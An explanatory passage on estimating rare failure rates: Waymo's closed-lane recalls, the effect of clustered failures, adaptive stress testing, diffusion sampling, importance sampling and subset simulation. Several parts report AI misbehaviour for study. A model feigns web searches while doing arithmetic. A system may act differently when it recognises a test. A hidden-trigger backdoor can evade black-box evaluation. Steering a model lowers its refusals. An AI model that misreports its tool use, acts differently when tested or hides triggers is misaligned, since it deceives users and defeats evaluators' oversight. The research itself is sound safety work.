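Waymo described the first events in a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced new precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

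The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo said all of them had the defect. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the software four days later. The update was meant to help the cars recognise work zones better and slow down when they might be in one.

It did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo had released a further update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026), so the last three incidents would be failures of the newest software. Press reports don't fully agree on the dates. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a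 closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, before that update.

California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The state also cited an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It still had no final fix at the end of November.

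Waymo said that the closed-lane events behind its November recall caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). (A separate November recall, about officers directing traffic by hand, did follow a collision.) A count of crashes would therefore leave out the closed-lane events, even though construction workers may have been in those lanes.

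In May, Waymo also recalled about 3,800 cars because they could enter flooded roads, after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) lists other recalls over the previous two years, including ones for towed vehicles, poles and stopped school buses. Roadworks and floods are familiar hazards, but a fleet can drive for a long time before it meets a particular layout of cones on a particular kind of road.

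### What clustering does to the bound

Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day because they ran similar software and met similar conditions. The zero-failure bound doesn't account for shared mistakes like this because it treats each trip as an independent chance to observe a failure.

Return to the driverless vehicle and its 10,000 trips, and suppose that a fleet makes them on real roads, 100 trips a night for 100 nights. On most nights nothing can go wrong. On a bad night, roadworks confuse the software and about seven of the 100 trips fail. If one night in 100 is bad, the failure probability per trip is

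0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0007, or 7 in 10,000.

If failures at that rate were independent, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 trips would be about 1 in 1,100. With clustering, the chance rises to 0.99^100, or 37%, because no failures occur whenever all 100 nights are good.

The bound has to change accordingly. A hundred nights without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that at most about 3 nights in 100 are bad. The failure probability per trip is therefore at most 0.03 × 0.07, or 21 in 10,000, where the ordinary zero-failure bound gives 3 in 10,000. In general, if failures arrive in groups of about k, the bound is roughly

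3k/n instead of 3/n.

Adding cars doesn't help. If the maker doubles the fleet to 200 trips a night, n doubles to 20,000, but a bad night now produces about 14 failures, so 3k/n stays the same. The maker needs more nights, or more cities with separate roadworks. (Conformal methods have a similar problem, because trips that share a night are not exchangeable with a trip on a new one.)

Clustering also makes an observed rate less certain. The June filing describes 13 entries into closed lanes on three dates. If the entries were independent, a 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about half the observed rate to 1.7 times it. If each date counts as a single event, the interval runs from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it, and this still ignores the different sizes of the groups.

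The value of k is itself an assumption. The maker can estimate it from failures that have occurred together, but a campaign with no failures provides no information about it. After a faulty software update, k might be limited only by the size of the fleet.

### A forecast from the wrong environment

OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model, described earlier, tries to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, from harassment to lying about a tool's results, and compared their rates in replayed conversations with their rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

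When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between one model and the next, replay also predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts allowed a comparison, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, replay did not beat the simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same. Many rates had barely changed.

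Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations from after the release of GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such types. At 95% confidence overall, this gives a detection floor of about 0.003%, or one conversation in 35,000. A type exactly at the floor would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The zero-failure bound for the same sample is nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that the audit would detect a new type from a single case.

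The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, a behaviour OpenAI already knew about, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so they had predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

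Chance can't explain an error this large. The data included about 200,000 conversations with the previous model. If the forecast used all of them, it was based on about three cases, while the actual rate would have produced about 70. The upper limit of a standard 95% interval around three cases is about nine, or 4.4 per 100,000 conversations.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the cause. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the rate in real use had to come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the test environment. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software generating replies in the test differed from the software that serves real users, and they have since corrected this difference. They estimate that the largest remaining error would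 have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

Better environments are possible but harder to build when a model acts on the outside world. A faithful replay for a coding assistant has to reproduce files, network services and the replies of other programs. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate these, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and a record of past tool replies. When another model had to choose which of two recordings was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. But a simulation that looks real to a judge may still give the wrong rate for a behaviour that depends on a small detail, as the browser result shows.

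Replay also can't include conversations that nobody has had yet. If a new model comes with a new tool, people will use it in ways that old records don't contain, much as Waymo's surface-street trips contained no freeway closures. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in real use.

### Whether most black swans were foreseeable

Flaws like these look avoidable afterwards, and some safety researchers argue that most so-called black swans were foreseeable events that analysts had left out. *Thinking the unthinkable* (2021), by Elisabeth Krausmann and Amos Necci of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed past industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards such as earthquakes, floods and lightning. It concluded that most were not black swans, because the knowledge needed to foresee them was already available.

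In 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey led to a fire at the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, which stored organic peroxides that had to stay cold. The flood disabled the main power supply, then the backup generators, and finally the refrigerated trailers that served as a last resort, and the chemicals caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the plant's insurer had pointed out the flood risk about a year earlier, though the staff seemed not to know. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate cooling systems would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, because the calculation would have ignored the possibility that one flood could disable every system.

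However, accident reviews tend to overstate how predictable the accidents were. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a neglected flood warning on file, and ten of them flood. Investigators will find a warning in all ten cases and may call every flood foreseeable, but a plant with a warning had only a 1% chance of flooding. To judge how useful the warnings were, they would also need to study the 990 plants that did not flood. Even so, a 1% chance may be enough to justify moving a generator.

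The Fukushima disaster is the hardest case to classify. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for about 6 metres. The company asked for further study of the method and did not build new defences. The tsunami on 11 March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high. An investigation commissioned by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

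Japanese courts have been less sure that the disaster was predictable. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, partly because the earthquake and tsunami were so much larger than the 2002 assessment had assumed that a sea wall based on it would probably have failed. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former TEPCO executives to pay damages. It found that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami, because the assessment was not reliable enough to require immediate action. Legal responsibility calls for a stricter test than risk analysis does, but the courts' doubts still count against the claim that the disaster was simply predictable. It seems fairer to say that TEPCO had a credible warning whose reliability experts disputed.

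Ord and colleagues' formula suggests how an assessor could have used such a warning without settling the dispute. The 2002 panel put the chance of such an earthquake on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly one in 500 a year. Suppose TEPCO had given the assessment only a 10% chance of being right, and assumed that a wave of the calculated height would damage a reactor core. The risk from such earthquakes alone would then have been one in 5,000 a year, twice the usual upper limit of one in 10,000 in nuclear safety assessments. To stay within that limit, TEPCO would have had to be at least 95% sure that the panel was wrong.

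## How adaptive search finds rare failures

Most of the tests described so far sample situations about as often as they occur in use, so the driverless vehicle's one-in-a-million glare fault can take a very long time to appear. But an engineer who wants to fix a fault mainly needs to know what triggers it, and can look for that directly. *Adaptive search* is testing that uses earlier results to decide which situations to try next, so as to reach failures sooner. The tester looks for where the system fails and how it is most likely to fail, rather than how often it fails.

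### What a search needs

A search runs the system in a simulator and varies its surroundings. A *disturbance* is anything in those surroundings that can differ from run to run, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian who suddenly stops. The *disturbance model* p(x) gives the probability of x, the whole sequence of disturbances in one run. For continuous disturbances such as wind speed, p(x) is a probability density. The model serves as the operating distribution for whatever the tester chooses to vary.

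Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

- *Falsification* means finding any x that makes the system fail.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the x with the highest p(x) among all those that make it fail.
- *Failure probability estimation* means finding the total probability of every x that makes it fail.

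Falsification needs only one example of a failure, so it can take far less work than estimating a probability. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Formal verification can prove this by checking every possible behaviour of a mathematical model, though Corso and colleagues note that it often can't be applied to large systems.

If each run returns only "pass" or "fail", testers searching for failures in a very safe system get almost no guidance, because nearly every run passes. They therefore use a graded measure of closeness to failure, such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and anything else on the road. A run in which the vehicle comes within 2 metres of a cyclist is more promising than one in which it stays 20 metres away, so the next run can be a variation on it. Extreme value theory also uses near-misses, but to extrapolate how often crashes happen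 rather than to choose what to test next.

Falsification on its own tends to return crashes that nobody could have avoided, since another car can always swerve into the vehicle's path at the last moment. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a manual review of 192 crashes generated by the search tool AV-Fuzzer. The other vehicle was to blame for 151 of them. A search that also looks for *likely* failures should return fewer such cases, provided the disturbance model gives reckless driving a realistically low probability.

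### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the likeliest failure by turning the test into a game against the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and its use on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It has three parts:

1. The simulator advances in short steps, and at each step a learning program, the *agent*, chooses the disturbance.
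2. The agent collects a score. At each step it receives ln p, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end of the run it receives a fixed reward if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't.
3. The agent repeats the run many times and learns which choices raise the total score. Engineers call this kind of trial-and-error learning *reinforcement learning*.

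Adding the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities steers the agent toward likely failures. If the disturbances are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Suppose the vehicle crashes after either a single 1-in-1,000 disturbance or a run of three 1-in-20 disturbances. The single disturbance scores ln(1/1,000) = −6.9, and the run of three scores 3 × ln(1/20) = −9.0. The agent therefore chooses the single disturbance, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 8,000 for the run of three.

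The reward for failure has to be large enough that an unlikely crash always scores higher than a likely near-miss. Otherwise the agent can score well by choosing ordinary disturbances that don't cause a failure.

Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a learning method that builds a branching record of the choices made so far. Most of its runs follow the branches that have scored best, and some follow branches it has rarely tried. Because their collision-avoidance software was a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read or reset, they had the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

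### What the search found in ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes during development. They defined a failure as a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

In one test, an adaptive search agent ran 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters, whose starting positions were drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a similar test with three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

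Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in several encounters the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. A pilot told to climb while above the other aircraft was then below it when the climb began. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the instruction before obeying it, or to accelerate suddenly towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because it omits the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive.

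The three-aircraft tests exposed a weakness in the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and instructions to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation as they drew closer horizontally. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it. The result is therefore good evidence that the search can find real design flaws, but weaker evidence that it finds ones nobody suspects.

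In another experiment, the agent controlled two simulators at once and looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. It found 28 from 2,700 starting positions, and 39 when it searched for the reverse. ACAS X is safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS in large sets of simulated encounters, but these averages don't show where it does worse. It tends to issue alerts later, which avoids needless ones but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending steeply.

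The 18 failures in 100 encounters don't mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version had a near mid-air collision in about one in 5,700.

Engineers have since used the method on other aviation software. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) applied it to the part of a commercial flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path. Moss wanted to find likely errors that conventional avionics tests, which check each written requirement, would miss.

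### Retraining a generator on the worst runs

An agent that searches for the single most likely failure has little incentive to find other kinds. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* aims to generate the full range of failures, each in proportion to its likelihood. It uses a *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, in this case sequences of disturbances.

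In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) start with random runs from the disturbance model and measure how close each came to failure. They set a cut-off that keeps the least safe 30% or 50%, and train a diffusion model on the disturbance sequences from those runs, each labelled with how close it came to failure. Then they use the model to generate new sequences with labels between the cut-off and failure, run them, and move the cut-off to keep only the least safe part of the new batch. They repeat this until the cut-off reaches failure.

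Adaptive search can be fast. If each round keeps the worst 30% and the model reproduces that group faithfully, 12 rounds of 10,000 runs each, or 120,000 runs in total, reach events with a probability of 0.3^12, about one in 1.9 million. The zero-failure bound requires about 5.6 million failure-free random runs to rule out events that rare. The labels can speed up the search by letting the model target cases beyond its training examples. On a simple two-dimensional problem, they cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

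To check whether the diffusion method missed failures, Delecki and colleagues ran random simulations of each of their five test problems until they had 1,000 failures. For a simulated moon lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings, this took 2 billion runs and 520 days of processor time. The diffusion method used only 100,000 runs. Afterwards, 67% of the sequences it generated caused a failure, and they were similar to 88% of the failures found by random simulation. Adaptive stress testing caused failures in 91% of its runs, but these were similar to only 3% of the failures found by random simulation.

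The gap was wider for a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, where the sequences contain 1,200 separate sensor errors. The diffusion method generated failures close to 98% of the genuine ones, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. These results are strong, but they can be checked this way only when random simulation can also reach the failures. For a one-in-a-billion failure, there would be no genuine examples for comparison.

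### A commercial truck planner

Until 2026, researchers had tried these methods almost entirely on simple academic driving software. In July of that year, Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both to the path-planning software of a commercial self-driving truck (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). Some of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks.

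In Warner and colleagues' main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every moment the simulator adds an error to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, and the typical error along the road is about 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres away. These errors were chosen as an upper limit on what the truck's sensors should be allowed, rather than measured on a real truck.

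In random runs, a standard academic driving model collided 40% of the time, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The table compares these random runs with the two searches. Each search had 1,000 training runs before the 300 counted in the table.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
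| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing found one narrow pattern, in which the sideways errors were almost the same in every collision and the errors along the road fell into three variants. The pattern was robust, at least in simulation. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres forwards or backwards, the trained agent still caused a collision in all 100 runs in each direction. Averaged versions of the three variants also caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

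Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion method found likelier and more varied failures. They show clearly that the failures were likelier, but their evidence for variety is limited because the 300 runs included only nine collisions and the published analysis of patterns covers only the other method. The lander and F-16 results support the claim better. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. The method may have found few collisions partly because it had fewer runs than in the earlier experiments, where it had 50,000 to 100,000.

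The 94.6% and 3.1% figures measure how well each search finds collisions, not the failure rate on the road, because both searches picked the sensor errors to cause collisions. In trial runs, Warner and colleagues kept the truck's software the same and changed only the agent's learning rate, which controls how quickly it adjusts. The share of collisions ranged from 3% to 96%.

For the rate at which this scenario ends in a collision when the errors are random, the relevant evidence is the 2,000 random runs, which give a zero-failure bound of 0.15%. Even that figure depends on the assumed errors, and it doesn't include how often real trucks meet such a cut-in. Warner and colleagues also didn't test whether the simulated collisions would occur on a real road. (Converting the finds themselves into a probability would require reweighting each one by how likely it was under the noise model.)

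Adaptive stress testing found far less likely collisions than the diffusion method did. The logarithm of the probability density averaged about −2,870 for adaptive stress testing's collisions and −1,491 for the diffusion method's. If these are natural logarithms, the densities differ by a factor of about 10^599. Under the assumed noise, the errors that adaptive stress testing found would in practice never occur. The agent was supposed to look for likely failures, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most likely ones.

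The collisions that adaptive search finds can still matter when the noise model rates them as extremely unlikely. The model treats the error at each moment as independent of the one before, so it gives a steady leftward bias a very low probability. A misaligned sensor could produce that bias on every trip. Warner and colleagues found that a leftward bias was necessary to cause a collision, and engineers can check for one directly, whatever probability the noise model gives it.

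Developers can also retrain a system on the failures a search finds. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to create dangerous but plausible traffic, then retrain the driving software on the resulting failures. On two public driving datasets, their search found 9% and up to 21% more collisions than the best earlier methods, and the retrained software became more robust.

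In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies, 16 of them on generating critical scenarios, to 21 practitioners at a car maker. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, but they doubted that the scenarios were realistic and questioned how a search can work when even a simple scenario has a great many variables.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

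Some systems offer no useful measure of how close a run came to failing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) made an early case for searching for failures in such learned agents using only a record of whether each run failed. They tested a program that drives a simulated car and another that keeps a simulated human body upright. Once trained, the typical body-control agent fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 runs used to train the agent.

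Earlier in training, however, the same agent fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting situation. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until it failed.

| Task | Random runs to find a failure (median) | Runs with the predictor (median) | Median speed-up |
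|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Body control | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The reduction in time was smaller. Finding a fall took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

The method works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a simpler method, rerunning every starting situation that had caused a failure during training. This found no failures in one body-control agent, because the agent had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others. The predictor did better because it generalised to similar situations. It would probably be much less useful for finding failures that only a more capable agent can commit, since the weaker versions would not have produced any examples of them.

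Developers of language models have automated a similar search. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to audit another. A researcher describes what to investigate in a few sentences. The auditing model then invents a situation, plays the user, simulates any tools the other model calls, and adapts each message to the replies. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

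A hesitant refusal can help the auditing model decide which approach to pursue, much as a near-miss would, although it can't be measured in metres. The tool performs falsification, because it can show that a behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how often real users would encounter it.

### What the search depends on

Suppose a vehicle fails only under one combination of 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, and each condition is equally likely to be yes or no. There are 2^20 combinations, so the failure probability is about one in a million. If a tester can see after each run how many conditions match the failing combination, they can find the failure in at most 21 runs. The tester starts with any combination, flips one condition at a time, and keeps each change that increases the number of matches.

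Now suppose every run shows only "pass" unless all 20 conditions are right. The tester can no longer learn anything by flipping conditions one at a time, and trying 10,000 different combinations gives only about a 1% chance of hitting the right one. In an intermediate case, the runs might give a signal for only ten of the conditions. The tester could settle those ten in 11 runs, but would then have to guess among 1,024 combinations of the rest.

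The same limit holds for any search when nothing around the failure reveals where it is. As long as every run returns the same uninformative pass, the results give the search nothing to adapt to, so it could have written down its n choices in advance. If the failure is equally likely to be hidden anywhere, each choice has a probability p of hitting it. The chance that at least one does is therefore at most

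p + p + … + p = np.

Random testing does almost as well when np, the number of runs times the probability of failure per run, is small. With 10,000 runs and a one-in-a-million failure, its chance of finding the failure is 0.995% instead of 1%. A tester may have good reason to look in one place first, but that reason comes from knowledge gained outside the tests.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives this limit for AI systems that misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. If the trigger depends on a secret cryptographic key, an evaluator with realistic computing power can't tell the system from a safe one by its answers, however many questions the evaluator asks. Access to the system's internals can help if they contain a measurable sign of the trigger.

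Adaptive search can find the vehicle's glare fault within a few hundred runs if stronger glare makes the vehicle drift a little further from its lane, because the search can follow the drift to the fault. But if the vehicle drives perfectly until it meets one exact mix of glare and road markings, the search does no better than chance. While every run looks normal, testers can't tell from the results which of these is true.

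A search that follows a trend towards failure can still miss failures elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source autopilots in situations such as merging and crossing a junction, and varied how much room other vehicles left. An autopilot that copes with a tight gap ought to cope with a wider one, and many test methods assume that it will. But each of the four autopilots built mainly from neural networks failed easier cases after passing harder ones in at least one type of situation, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Only one of the four conventional designs did so, in 3.9% of its lane changes. A search that always moves towards tighter gaps would miss those failures.

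## From failures found to a failure probability

The share of tests that fail in a search isn't the failure rate in real use, because the search draws some situations more often than they occur in real traffic. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more often the search drew each situation. In *importance sampling*, they draw tests from a distribution rich in failures, called the *proposal distribution*, and weight each result by the test's probability in real use divided by its probability under the proposal distribution.

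### Reweighting the tests

Let P(x) be the probability of trip x under the operating distribution, with f(x) again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum over all trips

p = Σ f(x) P(x).

Let q(x) be the probability of the same trip under the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [f(x) × P(x)/q(x)].

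The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × P(x)/q(x) over trips drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n trips from the proposal, weights each failure by P(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every trip on which the vehicle can fail.

Suppose there are only three kinds of trip, and the tester draws 1,000 tests that are mostly rain and glare.

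| Kind of trip | Share in real use | Chance of failure | Share of tests | Weight | Expected failures | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 | 10% | 9.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 1 in 100 | 40% | 0.025 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Strong glare | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.1 |

The vehicle fails in about 54 of the 1,000 tests. The weights of those failures add up to 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002. This equals the true failure probability, (0.01 × 0.01) + (0.001 × 0.1). The standard error is about a quarter of the estimate. Plain random testing would need about 75,000 trips to be as precise, and 1,000 random trips would probably include no failures.

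The large weight on ordinary trips is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. Suppose the vehicle also fails on one ordinary trip in 10,000, which raises the true failure probability to about 0.0003. The campaign includes only 100 ordinary tests, so there is a 99% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays near 0.0002. If one does fail, its weight of 9.89 raises the estimate to about 0.01, more than 30 times too high.

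### Looking for a good proposal

The best possible proposal would draw only trips that fail, each in proportion to its probability in real use:

q(x) = f(x) P(x)/p.

Every test would then be a failure with weight p, so a single test would give the correct value of p. But a tester can't write this proposal down without knowing which trips fail and what p is. As Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, this distribution of failures "is exactly what we are trying to estimate".

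Testers can still approach it in stages. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1999, starts with a proposal that has adjustable settings and repeats three steps:

1. Draw tests from the current proposal and run them.
2. Keep the failures and weight each one by P(x)/q(x). If failures are too rare, keep the runs that came closest to failing.
3. Change the settings so that the proposal matches the weighted failures as closely as it can. Cross-entropy is the measure of how poor the match is.

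In the example with three kinds of trip, a tester might start with 300 tests of each kind. About 3 rain trips fail, each with a weight of 0.03, and about 30 glare trips fail, each with a weight of 0.003. Each group's weights add up to 0.09, so the next proposal draws half its tests from rain and half from glare. It draws none from ordinary trips, which is efficient if those trips never fail but a serious mistake if they sometimes do.

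### Rare errors in language models

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method on language models that solve school maths problems. They took nine problem templates with blanks for names and numbers, made about 100,000 versions of each, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong.

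The failures clustered around particular values. On one template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The cross-entropy method adapted to sample such values more often. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

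The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote among 16 answers. With a vote among only 4, the saving on that template almost disappeared, because random slips were mixed in with the systematic errors. No other template gave more than about a 17-fold saving, and some gave none.

The estimates are precise enough to separate models that look the same on an ordinary benchmark. Kim and colleagues tested three models, which failed on 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of problems from one template. But even the lowest rate is 254 failures per million, while 99.999% accuracy allows only 10.

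Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution by altering the model itself. They measure the difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference to its activity as it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse a harmful request. Another model judges which of the altered model's replies are harmful. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

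A strongly altered model can produce replies that the original would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices, or let the original model take over after the opening words. They use the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to alter the model, how to blend the two, and when the original takes over.

500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. The weights are unusually reliable here because a tester with access to the language model can calculate the probability it assigned to any reply, whereas someone testing a driving system has to estimate P(x) from traffic data.

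Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which can't confirm values much below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. They also note that the method needs access to the model's internals and that the judge can be wrong.

### Subset simulation

A rare event is easier to estimate as a chain of more common ones. Suppose one trip in 10 brings the vehicle within 5 metres of another road user, one in 10 of those trips brings it within 1 metre, and one in 10 of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then

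1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

*Subset simulation*, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, estimates each factor separately. The tester runs 1,000 random trips, keeps the 100 that came closest, and sets a threshold distance that only those 100 came within. The tester then makes small random changes to those trips to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes a trip back outside the threshold. The rule for accepting changes also favours likelier trips, so that each kind of trip makes up the same share of the dangerous group as it would in real use. The tester then selects the closest tenth of this new group and repeats these steps until at least a tenth of the trips are failures.

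Reaching a one-in-a-thousand failure this way takes 2,800 runs, and a one-in-a-million failure takes 5,500. Plain random testing would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a one-in-a-million failure in 5,500 runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the one-in-a-million estimate would be about 23%, but the real error is larger because each new trip is a variation on an earlier one.

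Like adaptive search, subset simulation needs a graded measure of danger that leads towards the failures. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that combining subset simulation with a single adaptive proposal can concentrate the search on one failure mode and neglect the rest. In a two-variable example from the paper, nearly all the failure probability lies in two separate regions. A method that found only the more probable region would give a failure probability of about 0.7% instead of the true 1.1%.

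Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to language models that they could only send prompts to. Their framework, RareTrap, estimates how often a model runs on to an extreme length or repeats itself endlessly, which wastes computing power. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, one prompt in 10 produced a reply of at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words). One in 10 of those prompts led to at least 1,719 tokens, and one in 10 of those to at least 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

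0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one prompt in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average.

Eshra and colleagues repeated four of their estimates on open models five times each, and the averages agreed with the results of plain random sampling. They did not check accuracy for much rarer behaviour and make no claim about it.

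### Keeping some tests from the operating distribution

A proposal that concentrates on known failures may almost never draw an unknown one. The usual protection is a *defensive mixture*. The tester draws a fraction α of the tests from the distribution s(x) that the search produced, and the rest from the operating distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) P(x).

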